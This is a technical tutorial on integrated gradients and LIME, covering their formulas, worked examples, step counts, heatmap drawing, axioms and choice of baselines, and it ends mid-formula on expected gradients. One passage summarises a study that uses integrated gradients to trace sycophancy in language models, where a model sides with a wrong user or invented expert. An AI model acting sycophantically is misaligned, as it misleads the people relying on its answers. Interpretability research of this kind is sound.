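# Integrated gradients and LIME: explaining individual image and text predictions by pixel and word contributions

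## What the two methods do and the terms they need

Integrated gradients and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier. Each takes one image or text and a number the classifier produced for it, and works out how much each part of the input contributed to that number. The result is an *attribution*, a list with one entry per pixel, image region or word. Most people see it as a *heatmap*, the same list drawn as colour over the image or text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME at the University of Washington in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

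People often use either method to investigate a wrong prediction. Suppose a photo classifier labels a tabby cat "lynx" with a probability of 0.67. The classifier gives no reason for the label. An attribution is an attempt to explain it in terms of the parts of that picture.

### From pixels and words to a score

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give recognising a face and sorting mail as everyday examples in *Speech and Language Processing*. Most of the classifiers relevant here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples.

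A network takes numbers as input, and a digital colour image already consists of them. Each pixel is three intensities between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, so even a small picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers. Text has to be converted first. Software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's *embedding* in a table that the model learned in training. An embedding is a vector, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together, but a single value inside an embedding means nothing to a human reader. The network combines the embeddings, for instance by averaging them or joining them end to end, and classifies the result.

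The network's final output is one number per class, called a *logit*, which can be any real number. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the logits for the cat photo are 2 for lynx, 1 for tabby and 0 for dog. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

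The *score* that a method explains can be either the logit or the probability, and the two can give different explanations. Each probability has all the logits in its denominator, so a patch of the image can change the lynx probability without changing the lynx logit. If greying out the cat's collar lowers the tabby logit from 1 to 0 and changes no other logit, the lynx probability rises from 0.67 to 0.79. The collar then counts as evidence against "lynx" when the score is the probability, but has no bearing on it when the score is the logit. Ribeiro and colleagues explain class probabilities, and Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for an output between 0 and 1, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, treats the logit as the standard score. Anyone comparing two heatmaps of the same prediction should first check which score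 each one explains.

### The question behind an attribution

An attribution measures how much one part of the input, called a *feature*, contributed to a model's score. Attributions are easy to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each feature's value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products. For example, a spam filter's score might be 3 times the count of the word "free" minus 2 times the count of the word "meeting". An email with two instances of "free" and one of "meeting" then scores 6 − 2 = 4, with "free" contributing +6 and "meeting" contributing −2.

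The sign of a weight matters as much as its size. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and a headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor who sees all three, with their weights, can compare them with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction. The weights describe only the model. A large weight for "headache" means that the flu score depends heavily on that entry, but it doesn't show whether headaches are a good sign of flu.

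The word "contribute" also implies a comparison. The spam filter's +6 is measured against an email that doesn't contain "free". Sundararajan and colleagues observe that people commonly assign blame this way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They therefore define an attribution relative to a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for the absence of signal, such as an all-black image. LIME's reference, which is easier to overlook, is whatever it puts in place of the parts it removes, such as a flat grey patch.

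### Why the gradient alone falls short

In a neural network, the closest equivalent to a linear model's fixed coefficients is the *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes as each input value changes slightly. If raising the red intensity of one pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient for that value is 3. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for all 30,000 values of the small picture in one backward pass. The obvious next step is to multiply each input value by its gradient, just as a linear model multiplies each value by its coefficient.

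Sundararajan and colleagues call this product a reasonable starting point, and then show it failing on a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 0 at x = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x because 1 − x is then negative. Between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, the whole increase should be attributed to it. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and the gradient times the input both give x an attribution of zero.

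This flattening is called *saturation*, and it can occur without a sharp corner. Sarpong and Commey give the smooth example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), explained at x = 1 against x = 0. The output rises by 0.993 between the two points, while the gradient at x = 1 is about 0.034, so the local slope accounts for about 3% of the change.

Real classifiers saturate in more than one place. One is the softmax, where the slope of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The gradient therefore shrinks as the model becomes more confident, even when the prediction is wrong. In a two-class model this is fairly harmless, because it shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor and leaves the heatmap's pattern unchanged. Saturation deeper in the network does more damage. It can remove the gradient of the features that decided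 the prediction but leave the gradient of features that hardly mattered, so the heatmap highlights the wrong places. Sundararajan and colleagues saw this in an object-recognition network, where the gradients for a photo of a fireboat highlighted irrelevant features.

### Two ways past the flat spot

LIME replaces the tiny change with large ones. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with some parts missing, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model, the *surrogate*, to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution. A linear model's contributions are easy to read, and LIME assumes that the classifier behaves roughly like such a model near this input. In the ReLU example, if removing the feature means setting x to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0 and x receives the full attribution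 of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LIME does not guarantee this in general. If the score hardly changes on any of the copies similar enough to count, the surrogate's coefficients will be close to zero, as the gradient was.

Integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the actual input in small equal steps and records the gradient at each one. Each feature's attribution is its average gradient along this path multiplied by its total change from baseline to input. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the function's output. With many features, the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property known as *completeness*. For a photograph, the usual path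 runs from a black image through increasingly bright versions of the picture. For a text, it runs from embeddings of all zeros to the real ones, so most points along the path don't correspond to any text that someone could write.

The choice between the two often depends on access to the model. LIME needs only the classifier's output scores, and according to Ribeiro and colleagues even a yes or no for the class is enough. They used it on a random forest, a vote among 1,000 decision trees, which took averaged word embeddings as input. A decision tree's output changes in jumps and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero between jumps and integrated gradients would have had nothing to add up. LIME also works on a commercial model available only through a web interface, as long as the interface returns scores. Integrated gradients needs the model's gradients, which in practice means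 having the network's weights on a local machine. The network must also be differentiable from input to output, except at isolated points like the corner in ReLU.

The two methods also score different units. LIME scores the words of a text or the *superpixels* of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that it switches on or off as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues chose these units because people can't take in thousands of separate weights, but they acknowledged that the choice limits what LIME can explain. For example, no list of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Integrated gradients produces a number for every input value, which means three per pixel in a colour image and one for every entry of every embedding in a text. People then add these up to get a single figure per pixel or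 token. Positive and negative values can cancel in that sum, so a token with a total near zero may still have had strong effects in opposite directions.

Both methods are slower than computing a single gradient. LIME has to run the classifier on every altered copy, although scoring superpixels instead of pixels keeps the number of unknowns manageable. Integrated gradients requires a forward and a backward pass for each step along the path, which takes a lot of computation on large language models. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) applied it only to five models of about 8 billion parameters, because larger models would have been too slow and needed too much memory for their more than 25,000 prompts. They studied sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user or an authority who is wrong. They attributed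 the logit of each model's chosen answer to the tokens of the prompt, to see whether an invented expert's credentials or the expert's false claim had influenced that answer.

Both methods are still in use. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists LIME among the explanation methods common in practice. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), which concerns languages written from right to left, attributes LIME's continuing popularity to its speed and its ability to work with any model, even though its explanations are known to vary between runs. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms. Integrated gradients is still used mostly on image classifiers, according to *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026), which applies the method to a chemical plant. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence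 (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that pathology researchers have used it to highlight areas relevant to metastasis in slides of lymph nodes. For text, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a widely used way of estimating how sensitive a prediction is to the input tokens.

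## Computing integrated gradients for an image or a text

Integrated gradients gives feature i of an input x the attribution

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score, x′ is the baseline, and α marks a position on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front of it is the feature's total change from baseline to input.

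Integrated gradients can be computed by hand for a function of two features. Take F = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), so that the score rises from 0 to 6. The point at position α on the line between them is (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is 3α and averages 1.5 over the line. Multiplying this average by x₁'s change of 2 gives an attribution of 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by x₂'s change of 3 also gives 3. The two attributions add up to 6, as completeness requires.

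For any smooth function, the attributions add up to the total change in the score. As α grows, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of each feature's gradient times the feature's total change. In the example, the rate is 6α + 6α = 12α. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the score, and integrating each feature's part separately gives the attributions.

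### Replacing the integral with a sum

Nobody can integrate a large network's gradient by hand, so software samples it at a limited number of points:

1. Choose the score, such as the logit for "lynx", and the baseline.
2. Make m inputs evenly spaced along the line from baseline to input.
3. Compute the gradient of the score at each one.
4. Average the gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the input value minus the baseline value.
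6. Add up the attributions and compare the total with the change in the score.

Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the far end of each step, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. With four steps, the calculation for x₁·x₂ is as follows.

| α | Point | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | (1.5, 2.25) | 2.25 | 1.5 |
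| 1 | (2, 3) | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.875 | 1.25 |
| Average × change | | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The total is 7.5 when it should be 6. Each sample comes from the end of its step, where the gradients are largest, so the sum is too high. Twenty steps reduce the total to 6.3, and a hundred reduce it to 6.06. Sampling at the middle of each step gives exactly 6, even with a single step, because the gradients in this example grow linearly. The trapezoid rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, is also exact here. A real network's gradients change nonlinearly and sometimes abruptly along the line, so none of these rules is exact for it.

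*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of such a sum. Each step adds half the slope of the sampled quantity times the square of the step's length. In the example, the sampled quantity is 12α, which has a slope of 12, so four steps of length ¼ add 4 × ½ × 12 × 1/16 = 1.5, which equals the overshoot. Doubling the number of equal steps therefore halves the error. Under this bound, points reduce the error most where the gradient is changing fastest, so the paper's algorithm concentrates them there.

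The number of steps needed depends on how nonlinear the model is. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documents a widely used PyTorch implementation. Its default is 50 steps, spaced unevenly using Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which is very accurate for smooth functions. The tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, uses 240 steps for an image of a fireboat and 55 for one of a panda, and warns that an accurate answer can take thousands.

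Language models tend to need more steps, so a default of 50 is best treated as a first guess. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The error levelled off at around 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 for it. The number can also vary between runs on one model. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 steps for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

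### Checking the total

The check in step 6 adds almost no computation, since it needs only the scores at the two ends of the line. Captum can return the gap as the "convergence delta". *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth score, the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of the total. If the gap is large, more integration steps are needed.

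A small gap does not guarantee that the individual attributions are accurate, because errors in different features can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂² on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the correct attributions are +1 and −1. Four steps, with the gradient taken at the far end of each, give +1.25 and −1.25. Both are 25% off, but their sum is zero, which matches the change in F, so the gap is zero. A safer test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions change.

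*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) ran a test of this kind for a related method that divides the change in the output among paths through the network. On 1,012 validation images of one class, the gap in the total started below 1%. By 64 steps, the list of largest contributions overlapped with the list at 512 steps by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

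The completeness check also catches programming mistakes that don't show in a heatmap. *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020), a Keras tutorial, computes gradients with respect to pixels rescaled to run from −1 to 1, but multiplies them by differences on the original scale of 0 to 255, so every attribution is 127.5 times too large. The heatmap's pattern doesn't change because the factor is the same for every pixel, and the tutorial's code doesn't include a completeness check.

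The effects of different pixels can also cancel inside the integral. In TensorFlow's example, the probability of "fireboat" climbs early on the line and is nearly flat from α = 0.6 onwards, ending at about 40%. Where the score is flat, the features' effects add up to zero, but individual pixels can still have large gradients of opposite sign, and these go into the average. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that such flat stretches contribute disproportionately to the attributions of image classifiers. Using more steps doesn't change this, because the gradients are real and the sum already measures them correctly.

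### Drawing the numbers over an image

A colour image has three attributions per pixel, but a heatmap needs one. Suppose a pixel has +0.04 for red, −0.03 for green and +0.01 for blue. Adding them gives +0.02, which keeps the direction of the pixel's effect and leaves the map's total equal to the change in score. Adding their absolute values gives 0.08, which measures how strongly the pixel is involved but loses both properties. TensorFlow's tutorial adds absolute values, so a bright area in its maps may have lowered the probability of the class.

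That distinction matters for a wrong prediction, because the evidence against the wrong label is part of the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs when they explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red over a grey image. The edges of the lesions came out green and the interiors red, whereas an absolute-value map would have shown the lesions as solid blobs. They concluded that the network was focusing on the boundaries.

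Visualization tools give these options similar names, and their defaults are easy to miss. Seldon's explanation library shows absolute values by default. Captum can show all, positive, negative or absolute values, and it applies the choice after reducing each pixel to a single value. Nain's code discards negative values before averaging the colours. A pixel with +0.04 for red and −0.06 for green has a net effect of −0.02, but it still appears in Nain's positive map because the code has already discarded the green value.

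The next step is to convert attributions to brightness. If one pixel has an attribution of 10 and its neighbours have 1, scaling to the maximum draws the neighbours at a tenth of full brightness, which makes them hard to see. Clipping at 1 draws them all equally bright and hides the tenfold difference. By default, Captum clips the top 2% of the total attribution, which can be very different from the top 2% of pixels. For example, if 100 pixels have an attribution of 1 and one pixel has 50, that one pixel holds a third of the total. It therefore sets the top of the scale, so nothing is clipped and the other 100 pixels are nearly invisible.

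Nain's tutorial draws the same attributions for a photo of an elephant in two ways. The first drawing keeps even the faintest positive pixels. The second drops the weak pixels that together hold 28% of the total, smooths away small specks and outlines at most three connected regions. The edges of these outlines depend on thresholds that Nain chose for display, even though an outline can look like a finding about a part of the elephant.

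Colour scales can reverse the apparent meaning of a pixel. Suppose attributions run from −1 to +9 and the software stretches a blue–white–red scale from the lowest value to the highest. White then falls at +4, and a pixel with +2 looks blue, the usual colour for evidence against. White means zero only if the scale is symmetric, here from −9 to +9. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, the drawing guide of another attribution library, shows how much the choice of range and colours matters. Someone comparing two maps should use the same sign rule, clipping and colour range for both, because otherwise the differences may come entirely from the drawing.

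### One number per token

For text, the line from baseline to input runs through embedding space. With a baseline of zeros, each token's embedding at α = 0.5 keeps its direction but has half its original length. Each embedding entry gets its own attribution, so a prompt of 95 tokens with 4,096 entries per embedding has 389,120 attributions.

The usual way to get one number per token is to add up the attributions of its embedding's entries, keeping their signs. If a token's embedding had only three entries, with attributions of +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1, the token would get +0.4. The tokens' attributions still add up to the change in score. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same sum for models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. Its baseline masks the whole prompt, so each prompt token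 receives a share of the effect of inserting the prompt.

If the software has split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", adding the fragments' attributions gives one figure for the whole word. Unlike averaging, addition keeps the total attribution unchanged. The same method works for phrases, sentences or whole sections of a prompt.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that classifies questions by the kind of answer they need. The phrase "how many" received high attributions for numeric answers, as it should. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" pushed the network towards "yes or no". The network learned this correlation in training, and the attributions reveal it because they score every word, including those nobody would have thought to check.

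A classifier has one score per class, but a language model produces its answer one token at a time, with a separate score for each token. For the translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues computed a separate attribution for every output token, and traced the German "morgen" mostly to "morning". With a language model, it is simpler to make the answer a single token. In their study of sycophancy, Nguyen and colleagues ended each multiple-choice prompt with "My answer is" and explained the logit of the letter from A to D that the model rated most likely to come next. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, which is suited to explaining why a model preferred the wrong answer.

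Nguyen and colleagues then divided the sum of the positive attributions on the text about the invented expert by the sum on that text and the question together. This share was higher when the model's answer followed the expert than when it did not, in 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout. The difference was statistically significant in 24.

Leaving out negative attributions mattered because about half of all tokens had one. Suppose the expert's text contains tokens with +5 and −4, and the question contains one with +2. The expert's share is 1/3 with signed values, 5/7 with only positive values, and 9/11 with absolute values. Nguyen and colleagues rejected signed values because positives and negatives can cancel in the denominator and make the ratio extremely large. They also found that the most negative tokens were mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of". *Real Images,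 Worse Judgments* (2026) reports absolute shares, computed with only 8 steps, for a model that processes both text and images. Other language models needed hundreds of steps.

Negative tokens can matter more in other kinds of text, such as a model's written reasoning. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), which attributes a model's final answer to parts of that reasoning, warns against dismissing negative tokens, because a wrong attempt may lower the probability of the correct answer and still be a necessary step towards it.

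In language models, the opening tokens often receive implausibly large attributions. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the word "The" at the start of the prompt scored 101.1, three times as much as any other token. The share of responses in which the first token scored highest ranged from 0.1% in one model to 37.4% in another. To reduce the problem, they varied the opening text and excluded the prompt's framing from the calculation. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a similar problem when attributing a prediction of a word such as "liberal". Early tokens received so much of the attribution that they obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered most to the meaning. The paper concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models, and gives the unfamiliar inputs along the line as the reason. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that totals over long passages can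 still be informative, but rankings of single tokens need more caution.

### The axioms behind the formula

Other formulas could also divide up a score. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for a way to choose between them by experiment and gave up. If deleting the highlighted pixels failed to lower the score, they couldn't tell whether the attribution was wrong, the model was misbehaving or the damaged image was simply unlike anything in its training data. They turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution ought to have:

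- *Sensitivity*: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this on a flat stretch.
- *Dummy*: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- *Linearity*: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The attributions for the lynx logit minus the tabby logit are therefore one map subtracted from the other.
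- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the change in score.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Implementation invariance is less obvious than the others. The networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) compute the same function by different arithmetic. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes +1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass the score back through the network layer by layer, give different answers for the two networks. Sundararajan and colleagues object that these methods' attributions depend on details of construction that don't affect any prediction.

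Integrated gradients is one of the *path methods*, which add up gradients along a straight or curved path from the baseline to the input. All path methods satisfy most of the listed properties. They use only gradients, which depend on the function and not on its implementation. An irrelevant feature has zero gradient everywhere, so it gets zero attribution. Derivatives and integrals preserve weighted sums, so the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. Completeness holds because the changes in score along any path add up to the difference between the scores at its ends.

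The proof of completeness needs some care, because networks with ReLU have corners where the gradient doesn't exist. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that the original proof assumed too little about the function. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the integral along that line is undefined. They proved completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, if the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Common networks have such a limit, and a path that runs exactly along a corner is a special case.

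The shape of the path matters for symmetry. For x₁·x₂ again, now with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas point out that x₁'s attribution is the area under the path and x₂'s is the area above it, within the unit square. The straight line gives each feature ½. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂, and raising x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Because the features play identical roles, their attributions must be equal, so of these paths only the straight line is acceptable.

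### Cost sharing and the Shapley alternative

Economists had already worked on a version of this problem, in which participants in a shared project must divide a total cost that depends on how much each one demands. The function F is the total cost, the input is the list of demands, and the baseline is zero demand. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 solution scales all the demands up from zero in proportion and charges each participant for the cost added by their own demand along the way. Integrated gradients uses the same formula.

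A rival solution, the Shapley–Shubik method, adds the participants one at a time at full demand and averages how much each adds to the cost over every possible order of arrival. The two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁. Under Shapley–Shubik, whichever feature arrives second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets ½ when the two orders are averaged.

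Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". The answer of zero for x₂ is correct in the sense that small changes to x₂ never affect the output on that line. But setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. So a dark patch on a heatmap doesn't imply that the model's output would have been the same without that patch.

Their practical argument is stronger. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features even in black and white, and the number of possible orders is the factorial of 10,000. Sampling a few orders is possible, but each takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. The intermediate images, which mix pixels from the photo and the baseline, may also be unlike anything in the training data.

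### Which axioms single it out

Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims of uniqueness that turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance together. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) traced the first error to a theorem borrowed from cost sharing. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither restriction applies to a class score, because a pixel can lower it. Allowing negative attributions also allows paths that double back, which the theorem doesn't cover.

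For x₁·x₂, one such path starts at (0, 0), goes anticlockwise once around the edges of the unit square, and then continues along the bottom and up the right-hand side to (1, 1). The attributions are −1 for x₁ and +2 for x₂. These add up to 1, so completeness holds, as do the other axioms in the claim. But x₁ gets a negative attribution even though the function never decreases as x₁ increases. No path that moves steadily towards the input, and no average of such paths, could produce this result.

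Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the claim by adding an axiom that excludes these cases. *Non-decreasing positivity* requires that no attribution is negative if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that follow a steady path or average over steady paths. The Shapley method is still one of them, because each order of arrival is a steady path.

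Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim with a path that is straight whenever two features have the same baseline value and the same input value, and curved otherwise. The symmetry axiom applies only in the first case, so it can't rule out the curved path. They describe their counterexample as artificial and see no reason to give up the straight path.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closed this gap with *affine scale invariance*, the requirement that changing a feature's units does not change its attribution. For example, a pixel's attribution should be the same whether its brightness runs from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. If every feature differs from its baseline, a change of units can make them all start at 0 and end at 1. Because the features then share the same two values, symmetry forces the path to be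 straight, and it stays straight when the units are changed back. The paper collects several sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

| Candidates | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods using a single steady path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
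| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks) |
| All methods with a baseline, smooth functions only | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity |

*Proportionality* requires that when a score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each attribution is proportional to the feature's value, as investors in a common fund might split the return according to what they put in. This is one of the conditions that the Shapley method does not meet. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients divides the total of 64 into 16 and 48, in the ratio of 1 to 3, while the Shapley method gives 19 and 45.

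*Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if one feature's gradient is never larger than another's, its attribution per unit of change isn't larger either. The rule for products of powers divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. With a baseline of zero, x₁²·x₂ gives two thirds of the credit to x₁ and one third to x₂, whatever their values. This is also why x₁·x₂ gave 3 to each feature at (2, 3), even though one value was larger. The Shapley method would split the credit for x₁²·x₂ equally. Sums of such products can approximate other smooth functions as closely as one likes, so continuity extends the rule to those functions.

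Given these results, the choice of formula depends on whether one accepts the axioms, and some axioms are easier to accept than others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for investors than for model inputs. They also doubt that any attribution method is best for every purpose, since economists have shown that no cost-sharing method can have all the properties people might want.

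## Choosing the baseline and the path

The axioms determine the formula, but the user chooses the baseline, and a different baseline can give quite different attributions. Take F = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) again, now with a baseline of (1, 0). The line between the two points is (1 + α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and x₁ changes by 1, so its attribution is 1.5. The gradient for x₂ is 1 + α, which also averages 1.5, and x₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is 4.5. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature's attribution was 3. The attributions add up to 6 in both cases because F is 0 at both baselines.

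| Baseline | Score at baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The rows are all valid, but each explains a different change in the score, depending on its baseline. The attributions add up correctly in every row, so the completeness check can't detect an unsuitable baseline.

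### Why a black baseline ignores black objects

With a baseline of (2, 0), x₁ has the same value at both ends of the line, so its attribution is zero. Yet setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the score from 6 to 0. Every black pixel also gets zero attribution when the baseline is a black image. A dark pixel with a brightness of 10 out of 255 gets some attribution, but its gradient is weighted only about a twenty-fifth as much as a white pixel's.

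*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the problem with a black baseline using a photo of a killer whale. The network recognises the whale, but the map doesn't highlight the black parts of its body. Such a map can be seriously misleading when the prediction is wrong. If a classifier mistakes a black cat for a panther because of its fur, a map with a black baseline attributes the prediction only to the eyes, whiskers and background, and a reader could easily conclude that the fur didn't matter. A white baseline allows black pixels to receive attribution, but white pixels then receive none.

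Sturmfels and colleagues trace the difficulty to the idea of "missingness". A participant can stay out of the cost-sharing games behind the formula, but the network needs a value for every pixel, and every value means something. In their example, a model has learned from health records that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of zero would then represent a medical emergency, and blood sugar would get no attribution for a patient whose level really was zero. LIME has the same problem with the colour it uses to fill in removed superpixels.

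Some fields have a natural baseline. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, explain a model that recognises physical activity from heart traces. They use a resting trace as the baseline because no heart produces a trace of zeros and cardiologists compare a trace with one taken at rest. They shift this resting trace in time until it best matches the trace under study, because misaligned heartbeats would create differences unrelated to the activity.

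A correctly classified photo of a tabby would be a poor baseline for the tabby that the classifier calls a lynx, because the two photos aren't aligned. The ears in one might lie over the sofa in the other, and the attributions would reflect the contents of both pictures.

### Baselines for images

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the input's score. They also want the baseline to contain no signal. A tiny, carefully designed change could make a photo of a microscope score zero for "elephant", but with that photo as the baseline, the map would show traces of the microscope. A black image and random noise both meet these requirements, although black may give cleaner edges.

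Image software often subtracts the dataset's average colour before passing a picture to the network. An array of zeros then represents a flat image of the average colour, so anyone who wants a black baseline should check that the code supplies one. The average colour is also a reasonable baseline because both black and white objects can receive credit, but pixels close to the average receive little or none.

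A blurred copy of the photo, used as the baseline, keeps the broad areas of colour and removes the detail, which matches most people's idea of missing visual information. But blurring hardly changes a pixel in the middle of a smooth area, so the map gives more weight to edges and texture. If a large patch of plain snow caused the label "lynx", the map could fail to show it.

A baseline of random noise doesn't favour any colour, but it will happen to match some of the photo's pixels, and those pixels will get almost no credit. Averaging the maps from many noise images fills these gaps. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried the most distant image possible, in which each value becomes 0 or 255, whichever is further from the original. No pixel can match, but this image is a high-contrast negative that still contains much of the photo's information.

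### Averaging over training examples

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace the single baseline with the training data. Their method, *expected gradients*, gives feature i the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

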